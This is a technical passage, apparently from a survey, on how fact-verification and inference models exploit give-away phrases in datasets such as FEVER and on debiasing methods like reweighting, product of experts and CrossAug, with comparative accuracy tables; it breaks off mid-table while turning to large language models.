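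A closed gap can also mean that the model has found a new shortcut. On the numerical test, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to recover completely, and it would be surprising if it had learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the examples have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of these are labelled neutral. Three simple rules of this kind get over 80% of the test right. ESIM also became substantially less accurate on MultiNLI, where the rules don't hold. In Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test, a misleading sentence is added to the end of each passage, so a model can learn to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) raises the same concern about question answering, that inoculated models may have fitted quirks of the challenge set.

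Inoculation also needs a training sample with a reasonable mix of labels. One stress test contains only contradictions, so a model trained further on it will learn to answer "contradiction" every time. It will do very well on the stress test and badly on the original test set, but this doesn't show why it failed before.

This limitation affects FEVER, because the symmetric set has no "not enough info" pairs. Thorne and Vlachos trained FEVER models further on the 708 development pairs of the symmetric set's later version. RoBERTa's accuracy on the 712 test pairs rose from 78.3% to 91.0%, while its accuracy on FEVER fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. BERT gained 12 points on the symmetric set and lost 8 on FEVER. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the drop on FEVER would mean the two datasets differ systematically. Thorne and Vlachos attribute it to the missing "not enough info" label.

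Another of their experiments supports this. When they mixed the same 708 pairs into the FEVER training data from the start, RoBERTa scored 87.0% on the symmetric test pairs and 88.1% on FEVER. One model can therefore do well on both, and the pairs don't contradict what models learn from FEVER. Breaking down the loss of FEVER accuracy by label would settle the question, since a missing third label should mostly lower accuracy on "not enough info" claims.

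On complete groups, the symmetric design means the inoculated RoBERTa must have used both the claim and the evidence to recover to 91.0%, though perhaps only through a crude rule such as matching negation.

A drop in accuracy on the standard set sometimes reflects conflicting cues. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tests inoculation, or extra training on counterfactual versions of the examples, on INFOTABS, where the evidence is a table. Changing the input distribution hurt a large RoBERTa model, and the researchers conjecture that it exploits cues in the original data that are missing from the new data, and vice versa. They expected a good model to handle both after the extra training, and take RoBERTa's failure as a sign that better models or training methods are needed.

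### Taking evidence away

Changing the evidence tests more directly whether a verifier uses it. Atanasova and colleagues deleted either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number or an adverb, keeping the remaining text grammatical. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, and asked three annotators per text whether the remaining evidence was enough to judge the claim. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. Because people supplied the new labels, a model that keeps its verdict after an irrelevant deletion is not counted as wrong.

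The researchers drew 1,000 texts from each of three situations:

| What the three models answered after the deletion | Share in which annotators found the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|
| All still gave a verdict | 43.0% |
| They disagreed | 82.3% |
| All answered that the evidence was insufficient | 97.2% |

When the models all predicted that the evidence lacked important information, they were nearly always right. When they all predicted that nothing important was missing, they were wrong more than 40% of the time. In one FEVER example, the claim is that Céline Dion's album Unison was originally released by Atlantic Records. The shortened evidence gives only a release date, but BERT still labeled the claim "supported". The models detected missing dates most often, in 63% of cases, and missing adverbs and similar modifiers least often, in 21%.

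The researchers selected this set using the models' own answers, so these rates don't show how often the models would make such mistakes on ordinary claims. They also don't show what the models used instead of the missing evidence. As Atanasova and colleagues note, a model that doesn't need the missing evidence may be following patterns in the claims or using what it learned before training on the task.

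Another test replaced each claim's evidence with evidence from a different claim that shared many words with the first, so the right answer became "not enough info". The models trained on FEVER gave that answer for 82% to 85% of claims. BERT trained on VitaminC did so for only 70%, although its training data consists of contrastive pairs. The new labels were assigned by rule, so a few could be wrong where the replacement evidence does support or refute the claim.

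When given claims with no evidence, models trained on FEVER or VitaminC labeled fewer than 4% of them "supported" or "refuted". This result doesn't rule out reliance on the claim's wording, and it is compatible with the drops on the symmetric set. A model could use the evidence to decide whether it is relevant enough for a verdict, then use the claim's wording to choose the verdict. Such a model would answer "not enough info" when the evidence is missing or unrelated, and "refuted" whenever relevant evidence accompanies a claim with "did not". Blank evidence is also unlike anything in the models' training, so this test may not show how they treat claims that come with evidence.

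Removing evidence tests whether a model needs evidence to reach a verdict. Testing whether the content of the evidence determines the verdict requires evidence that reverses the correct verdict, as in a symmetric or contrastive pair.

### Planting a cue

The most controlled approach is to add a cue to the data, so that the researcher knows exactly what it is and how well it predicts the label. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Truth over Tricks* with detectors that judge texts as real or false, again without evidence. They had the language model Llama 3 rewrite every text in two styles, such as one with simple words and one with complex words. In the training data, one style always went with real texts and the other with false ones. In the test data, they reversed the pairing.

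The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets.

| Planted cue | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama 3, prompted without further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 56.9% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 56.4% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 52.6% |
| Writer's supposed age | 73.4% | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| Writer's supposed gender | 74.3% | 74.0% | 53.6% |

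Difficulty can't explain a score of 7%. A model that finds a two-label test too hard will fall to about 50% when the labels are balanced, because it can only guess. To score far below that, it has to be systematically wrong, as happens when it follows a reversed cue. If BERT was wrong whenever it followed the word-choice cue and otherwise kept its usual 78.1% accuracy, it must have followed the cue in about 91% of its decisions (1 − 7/78.1).

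The last two rows serve as an unplanned control. Wan and colleagues asked Llama 3 to write as an old or young person, or as a man or woman, but human judges could not tell which it had attempted (an average kappa of 0.035, against 0.902 for the other styles). BERT lost only 4 to 5 points on these texts, which had no recognisable cue. Rewriting by a language model therefore does little damage in itself, and unfamiliar wording can't explain the 70 points lost with a real cue. Wrong labels can't explain that loss either, since people who checked the rewritten texts found that 91.2% still matched their original label.

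Wan and colleagues also looked at what the detectors had learned. A DeBERTa model's accuracy on the reversed test fell steadily during training. After training on texts with planted sentiment, the model was up to 26.7% better at classifying sentiment in other datasets, a task it had not been trained to do.

In a second experiment, they used cues already present in the datasets instead of planting them. They selected training and test texts so that, for example, false texts were mostly negative in sentiment in one and mostly positive in the other. This leaves less training data, which could lower accuracy by itself, so they compared each result with that of a model trained on an equally large random sample. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, DeBERTa scored 89.7% after random sampling and 31.0% with the sentiment reversed. On other datasets, the reversal made no difference or raised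 the score. The same model can thus depend on a cue in one dataset and not in another.

A planted cue that is always right shows what a training procedure will pick up, but not whether a particular verifier trained on FEVER depends on "did not", which is right about 83% of the time. The detectors also had little other information to use, whereas a model that sees evidence could learn to compare it with the claim. To adapt the method to claim verification, a researcher could add a harmless phrase to 80% of the refuted training claims and 20% of the supported ones, then reverse the shares in the test set. Repeating this with other shares would show how often a cue has to be right before the model relies on it more than on the evidence.

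### From results to conclusions

The table applies when the researcher has averaged several training runs and the drop is larger than both sampling error and the variation between runs.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The drop disappears when the class ratio is matched | The change in ratio caused it |
| Relabelling shows that the model was right on most of its supposed errors | Faulty labels caused most of it |
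| A model that played no part in choosing the examples shows no drop | Selection may have caused it, or the other model doesn't share the weakness |
| Accuracy is equally low whether the claim's wording suggests the right label or the wrong one | The examples are harder or unfamiliar, and there is no sign of reliance on wording |
| With claims and evidence matched, accuracy is much lower where the wording suggests the wrong label | The model relies on the claim's wording or on something that goes with it, such as parametric knowledge |
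| A little training on debiased data closes the gap and the standard score holds | The model can do this test, and its original training didn't prepare it; the cause may be a cue or unfamiliar wording |
| The gap stays open after such training | The model or the extra training is inadequate, and reliance on a cue is neither shown nor excluded |
| The gap closes but the standard score falls | The two sets differ in cues or label mix, and results for each label are needed to tell which |
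| The model keeps its verdict after losing evidence that the verdict requires | It reached the verdict from something else, such as the claim or parametric knowledge |
| The model answers "not enough info" without evidence but keeps its verdict when contrastive evidence reverses the right one | It uses evidence to decide whether to give a verdict, but not reliably to decide which |
| Accuracy falls far below chance when a planted cue is reversed | This training procedure makes the model depend on that cue when the cue is as reliable as the planted one |
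| There is little or no drop | The model doesn't depend much on the cue that the test set balances, but may depend on others |

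## Training with the cues removed, and what that costs

If a verifier appears to rely on give-away phrases, a researcher can retrain it so that those phrases no longer help. Rewriting FEVER's training claims by hand would cost too much, so researchers have instead changed how much each claim counts in training, added automatically written pairs, or corrected the model's output afterwards. They tested most of these methods between 2019 and 2024 on BERT and models of similar size, so the scores below apply to that generation of models.

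### Giving the exceptions more weight

Schuster and colleagues kept FEVER's training claims as they were and gave each one an extra weight, αᵢ. They first defined the bias of an n-gram wⱼ towards a label c:

b(j,c) = Σᵢ I[wⱼ in claim i] (1 + αᵢ) I[yᵢ = c] / Σᵢ I[wⱼ in claim i] (1 + αᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, and I[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If every αᵢ is zero, the bias is the plain share of the n-gram's claims that have the label. The weights are the positive values that minimise

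Σⱼ max_c b(j,c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term takes the label that each n-gram favours most and adds up those shares over the whole vocabulary. With three labels, a share can't fall below one third, which it reaches when the n-gram predicts nothing. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This calculation happens once, before training. The model then minimises the weighted loss

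Σᵢ (1 + αᵢ) L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where L is the ordinary loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

Reweighting lowered the refuted share of claims containing "did not" from 83% to 35%, and all ten of the bigrams listed earlier ended between 30% and 35%. Suppose 83 of 100 claims containing "did not" are refuted. If those 83 keep a weight of 1, the other 17 need a weight of about 9 each to bring the refuted share down to 35%. The real weights differ because each claim contains many n-grams, but the example shows a weakness of the method. A few exceptions provide most of the training signal for the phrase, and a labelling mistake in one of them also counts about nine times.

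In the 2019 paper, BERT's accuracy on the new symmetric pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. The loss on FEVER disappeared when Schuster and colleagues repeated the comparison with five seeds. The reweighted BERT scored 85.95% on FEVER, against 85.85% for the ordinary one, and gained 4.2 points on the new pairs. *CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) also tested reweighting with five seeds and reported a gain of 3.1 points on the new pairs and a loss of 0.6 on FEVER. For BERT, then, reweighting improves accuracy on the new pairs by only a few points and lowers it little, if at all, on FEVER. ESIM did worse in the 2019 paper, losing 4.8 points on FEVER and gaining 3.4 on the new pairs.

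### Training next to a claim-only model

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues let a claim-only model decide which examples matter. Their main method, a product of experts, multiplies the probabilities that the claim-only model and the full model give to each label:

p_C(k) = p_B(k) p_M(k) / Σₖ′ p_B(k′) p_M(k′)

B is the claim-only model, M is the full model, and C is their combination. The full model's training loss is −log p_C(y), where y is the correct label. After training, the researcher discards the claim-only model and uses the full model alone.

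In ordinary training with two labels, each example pushes the full model's output towards the right label in proportion to 1 − p_M(y), so an example hardly changes the model if it already gives the right label a high probability. In a product of experts, the push is proportional to 1 − p_C(y), which is also small when the claim-only model gives the right label a high probability. The table shows this for an invented claim-only model that gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 whenever the claim contains "did not". The probabilities in the table are those of the right label.

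| Pair | Claim-only model | Full model | Product | Ordinary push | Push in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did not", refuted | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "Did not", supported | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No cue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Did not", refuted, later in training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| "Did not", supported, later in training | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

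Suppose 90 of every 100 claims with "did not" are refuted. In ordinary training, a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 receives a total push of 45 towards "refuted" and 5 towards "supported", so it learns to associate the phrase with "refuted". In the product, both pushes are 9 (90 × 0.1 and 10 × 0.9) and cancel out. The full model therefore learns nothing from the phrase alone and has to use the evidence to reduce its loss further.

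The two pushes cancel only if the claim-only model's confidence matches the real share of "did not" claims that are refuted. If it gave "refuted" a probability of 0.99, the push toward "refuted" would be 0.9 and the push toward "supported" would be 9.9, so the full model would learn to associate "did not" with "supported".

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' method raised BERT's accuracy from 56.49% to 66.25% on the symmetric pairs and from 85.99% to 86.46% on FEVER. (*Learning from others' mistakes* reprints the last figure as 84.46%, which wrongly suggests a drop.) Lee and colleagues averaged five runs of the method and got 65.30% on the symmetric pairs and 86.50% on FEVER. Their baseline was higher on the symmetric pairs, so the gain there was 6.5 points instead of 9.8, but accuracy on FEVER again did not fall.

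A second method from the same paper, debiased focal loss, multiplies the loss of each example by (1 − p_B(y))^γ. With the paper's setting of γ = 2, the method raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs to 64.02% but lowered it on FEVER to 83.07%. The invented example suggests why. The 90 refuted claims would each get a weight of 0.01 and the 10 supported claims 0.81, so supported claims would carry 90% of the total weight, reversing the cue instead of removing it. With γ = 1, the two groups would have equal total weight. Real claim-only models are less regular, but the calculation is a reason to be wary of a strong penalty.

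### Letting a weak model find the cues

Both methods require someone to know that the cue is in the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* describes a product of experts that doesn't require this. It replaces the claim-only model with TinyBERT (4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million), which takes both the claim and the evidence as input but is too limited to learn much beyond surface patterns. The researchers train TinyBERT on the same data, freeze it, and then train BERT in combination with it.

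A manual review of 1,000 MultiNLI examples that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence showed which patterns it had learned. It had predicted "contradiction" in 46% of them, nearly always because the hypothesis contained a negative word. It had predicted "entailment" in 51%, mostly where the two sentences shared five or more words. TinyBERT had therefore learned two of the best-known cues, and the method had exposed them without anyone specifying them in advance.

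The results on FEVER are weaker than with a claim-only model. BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs rose from 55.13% to 59.95%, averaged over six runs, while its accuracy on FEVER fell from 85.61% to 81.97%. Adding the ordinary loss back in, with a weight of 0.3, raised accuracy on FEVER to 85.29%, almost its original level, but lowered accuracy on the symmetric pairs to 57.86%.

In one experiment, researchers added a character to each hypothesis in 20,000 MultiNLI examples. The character revealed the right label with a chosen probability in the training data and was random in the test data. When it was right in at least 60% of the training examples, BERT's accuracy fell more slowly with the product of experts than with ordinary training. When it was nearly always right, the product of experts failed too, because there were hardly any training examples in which following the character gave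 the wrong answer. "Did not", which predicts the right label about 83% of the time, leaves enough exceptions to learn from, but "nobody" in SNLI may not, because it occurs almost only in contradictions.

### Adding pairs in which the cue fails

If the data has too few exceptions, a researcher can create more. Lee and colleagues' method, CrossAug, automates the four-pair construction of the symmetric test set. It starts with a supported claim, for example that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days. A language model trained on pairs of true and false claims rewrites the claim with "less than 10 days" instead. The program then looks for the replaced words in the evidence and makes the same substitution there. Pairing each claim with each evidence text produces three new pairs, two refuted and one supported.

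The program changes the evidence only if the rewriting replaced at most three words, since longer replacements often produce nonsense. Even short replacements can read oddly, as in the published example, where filming "took place less than 10 days in Arizona". CrossAug added 58 new pairs for every 100 in the training data.

BERT trained on the enlarged data scored 68.90% on the symmetric pairs, compared with 58.77% for ordinary training, and lost 0.8 points on FEVER. Adding paraphrased claims instead left the symmetric score almost unchanged at 59.02%, so the extra data alone does not explain the gain. The changed evidence matters most, since adding only the pairs with rewritten claims and original evidence gave 61.00%, while adding only those with original claims and rewritten evidence gave 67.06%. In the latter pairs, the model sees a familiar claim with the opposite label, so it can't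 use the claim's wording to tell the labels apart.

CrossAug also works with very little data. A BERT trained with it on 2,427 FEVER examples, 1% of the training data, did better on the symmetric pairs than an ordinary BERT trained on the full training set. With so few examples, the product of experts gave little or no improvement on those pairs.

But part of CrossAug's success may come from another shortcut. Because the program copies the same replacement into the claim and the evidence, the changed words appear in both texts of a supported pair and in only one text of a refuted pair. A model can label all four pairs by checking whether those words match. This also works on the Tim Roth and Telemundo pairs in the symmetric set, so a high score there doesn't show whether a model is matching words or verifying claims.

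Training on VitaminC, with its contrastive evidence from real Wikipedia edits, reduces this risk because the claims need not repeat the evidence's words. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* reports that adding VitaminC to FEVER's training data raised ALBERT's rate of changed verdicts from 56% to 86% and its accuracy on the symmetric set from 81.18% to 91.57%. Its accuracy on FEVER fell by only 0.8 points, from 95.07% to 94.24%.

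This is the best balance of gain and loss among the additions to the training data, but it required a dataset of nearly half a million pairs. About a third of them were made from FEVER's claims by the symmetric construction, so the model may have learned something about that construction as well as about verification. Training on contrastive data can also introduce a weakness that neither score measures. In the swapped-evidence test described earlier, BERT trained on VitaminC alone was worse than the models trained on FEVER at recognising unrelated evidence as insufficient.

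### Further training without forgetting

Thorne and Vlachos used much less new data: the 708 development pairs of the later symmetric set. As the discussion of inoculation showed, further training on these pairs lowers accuracy on FEVER, probably because they lack the label "not enough info". Losing an old skill while learning a new one is called catastrophic forgetting, and elastic weight consolidation is a way to limit it. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new pairs:

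L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after training on FEVER, and θᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ, an estimate of the Fisher information, is large if a small change in that parameter would greatly affect the model's predictions on FEVER. The penalty therefore holds the important parameters close to their old values and lets the others move. If every Fᵢ is 1, the method becomes ordinary L2 regularisation, which holds all parameters equally.

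| Training | BERT on FEVER | BERT on symmetric | RoBERTa on FEVER | RoBERTa on symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.88% | 74.77% | 88.12% | 78.34% |
| Further training on 708 pairs | 78.82% | 87.07% | 82.51% | 91.01% |
| The same with L2 | 79.90% | 86.66% | 83.14% | 90.98% |
| The same with elastic weight consolidation | 82.23% | 85.11% | 85.12% | 89.63% |
| 708 pairs mixed into FEVER from the start | 86.87% | 79.24% | 88.11% | 87.03% |

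For BERT, elastic weight consolidation recovered 3.4 of the 8.1 points lost on FEVER but lost 2.0 of the 12.3 points gained on the symmetric set. Thorne and Vlachos also varied the settings and found that, for the same gain on the symmetric set, accuracy on FEVER always fell less with this method than with plain further training.

For RoBERTa, mixing the pairs into the FEVER data looks like a better trade-off, since it did not lower accuracy on FEVER and ended only 2.6 points below elastic weight consolidation on the symmetric set. BERT gained much less from mixing, which Thorne and Vlachos attribute to dilution, since the 708 pairs are less than 1% of the combined data. Elastic weight consolidation is still useful when a model is already trained and repeating the whole training run would take a lot of compute.

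All the methods in this table train and test on pairs that the same people wrote in the same way, so their gains are not comparable with those of models trained only on FEVER.

### Subtracting the claim's effect at prediction time

CLEVER, a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the training data unchanged. It trains a claim-only model and a separate model that sees both texts, then subtracts the first model's output from the second's when it makes a prediction. Suppose the model with both texts gives "supported" a score of 1.2 and "refuted" a score of 2.0, and the claim-only model gives 0.3 and 2.4. After subtraction the scores are 0.9 and −0.4, so the verdict changes from "refuted" to "supported". (These numbers are invented.)

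In their 2025 survey of attacks on fact-checkers, Liu and colleagues report that CLEVER was at least 5.85 points more accurate on unbiased claims than CrossAug and variants of the product of experts. When Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024) independently reran CLEVER for *Causal Walk*, it scored 78.68% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims, compared with 82.14% for a plain BERT. On a set of adversarial FEVER claims, it scored 59.85%, compared with BERT's 59.08%. They did not test it on the symmetric FEVER pairs, so their result doesn't contradict the survey's figure, but it does show that CLEVER's subtraction can lower accuracy.

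Subtracting the claim's effect also can't remove a cue in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues found such a cue in PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that need several evidence sentences. A sentence beginning "The post was flagged as part" occurs 85 times in the training set and is strongly associated with refuted claims. A model can use this cue to predict the label without combining the other sentences.

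Their own method, Causal Walk, treats the claim and its evidence sentences as points in a network, called a graph. It follows likely paths from the claim through the evidence and judges each path. It then applies a formula from causal inference called front-door adjustment:

P(L | do(G)) = Σᵣ P(r | G) Σ_g P(L | r, g) P(g)

G is the claim-evidence graph, L is the label and r is a path. For each path, the inner sum averages the label's probability over many graphs g, so the result should depend on the path and not on what usually appears with it. The program approximates this average with five typical graphs for each label.

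Causal Walk scored 90.19% on FEVER and 62.13% on the adversarial claims. Without the adjustment, it scored 87.86% and 60.86%, so most of its advantage over plain BERT on FEVER comes from the graph and the path-based design. On PolitiHop, the adjustment added 3 points, but the scores there differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests a test set of about 200 claims and only six more correct answers.

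Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to build a symmetric version of PolitiHop. Causal Walk scored 57.02% on it, and the best of the three other methods, a version of CLEVER with the same kind of graph network, scored 52.05%. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 342 pairs, which would make the difference 17 correct answers. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±7.5 points. None of the four models scored far above the 50% expected from guessing.

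The theory behind the adjustment also assumes that the bias doesn't affect which path the model takes. But the model learns from the same labelled examples which path to take, so it could learn to go to the sentence about the flagged post.

### The scores side by side

Few of these papers state which version of the symmetric set they used, but in three of the unclear cases it can be worked out from the scores. As shown earlier, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' scores fit the 717 new pairs of 2019. All eight average scores that Lee and colleagues report correspond to whole numbers of correct answers over five runs on the same 717 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The two scores for ALBERT match 578 and 652 correct answers out of the 712 test pairs in the later version, and neither score is possible on 717 pairs.

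The table shows accuracy before and after each treatment, in percent. "Later" means the test half of the later version.

| Method and source | Model | Debiased test set | Standard set | Debiased set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, Schuster and colleagues | ESIM | 2019 | 80.8 → 76.0 | 55.9 → 59.3 |
| Reweighting, Schuster and colleagues | BERT | 2019 | 86.2 → 84.6 | 58.3 → 61.6 |
| Reweighting, the same with five seeds | BERT | 2019 | 85.85 → 85.95 | 57.46 → 61.62 |
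| Reweighting, Lee and colleagues | BERT | 2019, by calculation | 86.15 → 85.56 | 58.77 → 61.87 |
| Product of experts, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | 2019, by calculation | 85.99 → 86.46 | 56.49 → 66.25 |
| Product of experts, Lee and colleagues | BERT | 2019, by calculation | 86.15 → 86.50 | 58.77 → 65.30 |
| Debiased focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | 2019, by calculation | 85.99 → 83.07 | 56.49 → 64.02 |
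| Product with a weak model, *Learning from others' mistakes* | BERT | Not named, probably 2019 | 85.61 → 81.97 | 55.13 → 59.95 |
| The same with ordinary loss added | BERT | Not named, probably 2019 | 85.61 → 85.29 | 55.13 → 57.86 |
| CrossAug, Lee and colleagues | BERT | 2019, by calculation | 86.15 → 85.34 | 58.77 → 68.90 |
| VitaminC added to FEVER | ALBERT | Later, by calculation | 95.07 → 94.24 | 81.18 → 91.57 |
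| Elastic weight consolidation, Thorne and Vlachos | BERT | Later | 86.88 → 82.23 | 74.77 → 85.11 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, Thorne and Vlachos | RoBERTa | Later | 88.12 → 85.12 | 78.34 → 89.63 |
| 708 pairs mixed in, Thorne and Vlachos | RoBERTa | Later | 88.12 → 88.11 | 78.34 → 87.03 |
| CLEVER, Zhang and colleagues | BERT | Adversarial FEVER | 82.14 → 78.68 | 59.08 → 59.85 |
| Front-door adjustment, Zhang and colleagues | Causal Walk | Adversarial FEVER | 87.86 → 90.19 | 60.86 → 62.13 |

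Only rows from the same source share a baseline and a set-up. For example, ALBERT's FEVER scores are so much higher than BERT's that the two groups must have prepared the data differently.

The drop alone is a poor way to rank these methods, because it also shrinks when a model does worse on the standard set. Reweighting reduced ESIM's drop from 24.9 points to 16.7, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on FEVER. BERT with elastic weight consolidation has a negative drop, since it scores higher on the symmetric set than on FEVER. A paper on debiasing should therefore report both accuracies.

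### Lost shortcut credit and lost skill

A model trained without the cues may score lower on the standard set because it no longer relies on give-away phrases to get some claims right. That drop is intended, since those correct answers weren't evidence of verification. But the score may also drop because the model has become worse at verifying claims.

A rough calculation shows how much accuracy a model could lose just by ignoring a cue. Suppose a third of the claims contain a cue that is right 90% of the time, as "did not" is in FEVER's development set, and the model is right on 85% of those claims when it uses only the evidence. Ignoring the cue would lower accuracy by 5 points on those claims, or less than 2 points overall. Even if the cue were right 97% of the time, the highest share among the ten bigrams listed earlier, the overall drop would be only 4 points. A model that had combined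 the cue with the evidence could lose somewhat more. Losses of about a point, as with CrossAug and VitaminC, may therefore come entirely from ignoring cues. A loss of 8 points, as with plain further training on the symmetric pairs, almost certainly includes some loss of skill, in this case the ability to recognise insufficient evidence.

A better test divides the standard set into examples that a claim-only model gets right and examples that it gets wrong. Losing shortcut credit lowers accuracy only on the first part, while losing skill lowers it on both. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues didn't do this for FEVER, but they report SNLI accuracy on the whole test set and on SNLI-hard, the 33% of it that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The third column shows the accuracy on the other 67%, calculated from those two scores.

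| Model and training | Whole test set | Hypothesis suggests the right label | Hypothesis suggests the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, ordinary | 84.24% | 92% | 68.91% |
| InferSent, product of experts | 80.35% | 84% | 73.69% |
| InferSent, debiased focal loss | 73.54% | 74% | 73.05% |
| BERT, ordinary | 90.53% | 95% | 80.53% |
| BERT, product of experts | 90.11% | 94% | 82.15% |
| BERT, debiased focal loss | 89.57% | 93% | 83.01% |

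With debiased focal loss, InferSent lost almost 11 points of accuracy on the whole test set but became more accurate on the hard part, and its accuracy is now almost the same on the easy and hard parts. We would expect this if nearly all of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. The results don't quite prove that, because a penalty that reverses a cue would also lower accuracy on the easy part and raise it on the hard part. BERT lost far less, presumably because it was better at the task and so depended less on the cues.

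Debiasing can also make a model worse at the task itself. *Learning from others' mistakes* replaced TinyBERT with a stronger helper that has 41 million parameters, and the main model's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 28%, below the third expected from random guessing. On HANS, the template-generated test of word overlap, the main model was right on 97% of the examples where high overlap is misleading and on 3% of those where it is not. A helper that can do much of the task properly is confidently right on most examples, so the main model learns almost nothing from those and mainly learns from the helper's mistakes. It had learned to treat overlap as a sign that the premise does not entail the hypothesis, rather than to ignore overlap.

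### Gains on one cue and losses on others

Removing one cue may leave a model just as dependent on another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested this on MultiNLI by training some models against cues in the hypothesis and others against word overlap. They evaluated all of these models on HANS and on a "hard" set, where the hypothesis alone suggests the wrong label.

| Trained against | Method | Hard set | HANS |
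|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary training | 77.55% | 61.88% |
| Cues in the hypothesis | Product of experts | 79.23% | 60.43% |
| Cues in the hypothesis | Debiased focal loss | 78.92% | 60.63% |
| Word overlap | Product of experts | 77.90% | 66.31% |
| Word overlap | Debiased focal loss | 77.66% | 69.26% |
| Both | Product of experts | 78.61% | 68.04% |
| Both | Debiased focal loss | 78.36% | 69.10% |

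The gains from training against either kind of cue barely carried over to the other. Training against cues in the hypothesis gave slightly lower scores on HANS, though the differences were smaller than the ordinary model's standard deviation between runs (1.9 points). Training against both kinds of cue kept most of each gain, but it requires knowing about both. FEVER has the same two kinds of cue, so a claim-only product of experts probably does little to reduce a verifier's reliance on word overlap.

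The weak-model version partly avoids this problem because TinyBERT learns several cues at once. This version raised BERT's mean accuracy across the two halves of HANS from 62% to 69% without anyone specifying word overlap as the target. But it didn't improve BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI's hard set (76.96% before and 76.54% after), and accuracy on the standard set fell by 3 points.

Lee and colleagues tested reweighting, the product of experts and CrossAug on three test sets besides FEVER's own. The table shows each method's change from ordinary training, in points.

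| Method | Symmetric pairs | Adversarial FEVER | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | +3.1 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Product of experts | +6.5 | +1.4 | +5.9 |
| CrossAug | +10.1 | +2.1 | +3.4 |

CrossAug has by far the largest gain on the symmetric pairs, which resemble its own training pairs. On Fool Me Twice, whose claims come from a game, it gains only about half as much as the product of experts. Small gains on the adversarial claims are expected, because those claims contain many difficulties unrelated to wording, such as arithmetic. The game's claims are a better test, though the best model labelled only 46.7% of them correctly, fewer than it would have by always answering "supported". The models probably got many of these claims wrong by answering "not enough info", a label the game doesn't use.

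### Whether the cue is still in the model

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues checked whether their treated models still made the same mistakes as a model that sees only the cue. They correlated the per-example losses of the treated and cue-only models. The correlation was lower than with ordinary training, so the treated models' answers depended less on the cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports the same result, though adding the ordinary loss raised the correlation again.

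This measures how a model answers, not what information it still holds internally. Belinkov and colleagues had earlier tried to remove the information itself. Their method trained the part of an InferSent model that turns text into numbers so that a hypothesis-only classifier could no longer predict the label from those numbers. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' comparison, the resulting model scored 66.27% on SNLI-hard, compared with 68.91% for ordinary training. They suggest that some of what a hypothesis-only model uses is also necessary for the task. Negation is an example, because a verifier needs to know whether a claim contains "did not" in order to verify it.

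A debiased verifier should therefore still represent the phrase but no longer predict the label from it alone. Accuracy on a symmetric set doesn't measure how lasting this change is. To test that, a researcher could freeze the verifier and train a small classifier to predict the label from the verifier's internal representation of the claim alone. If the classifier is as accurate as one trained on the verifier before debiasing, the link between wording and label is still available inside the model, and further training on ordinary FEVER claims could quickly bring the shortcut back.

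## Applying the test to large language models

The BERT-style models whose accuracy drops were measured had learned the task from FEVER's own training claims. Many newer verifiers are large language models that have had no training on the dataset and receive only an instruction, a claim and some evidence. They can still do well from the claim alone. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, prompted Llama 3 8B to judge a FEVER test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. It got 89.3% right with the correct evidence and 75.3% right from the claim alone, about 25 points better than guessing. Llama had no FEVER training from which to learn the annotators' habits, so something else must explain its claim-only score.

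### Wording, knowledge or memory

The most obvious explanation is parametric knowledge. A model trained on text about Magic Johnson can refute the claim that he did not play for the Lakers without relying on the words "did not". The model may also have been trained on the test claims and their labels, which have been public for years. Wording can still play a part, since a model trained on a lot of text may predict that a sentence like "she was only ever a singer" is false.

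A symmetric test set can't distinguish between these explanations, because a claim-only model scores 50% on complete groups under all of them. Changing the claims is more informative. The table shows what should happen to claim-only accuracy on a balanced two-label test, depending on where that accuracy came from.

| Change to the claims | Give-away phrases | Parametric knowledge | Memorised test data |
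|---|---|---|---|
| New claims about events after the training cutoff, written under the same instructions | Stays high | Falls to about 50% | Falls to about 50% |
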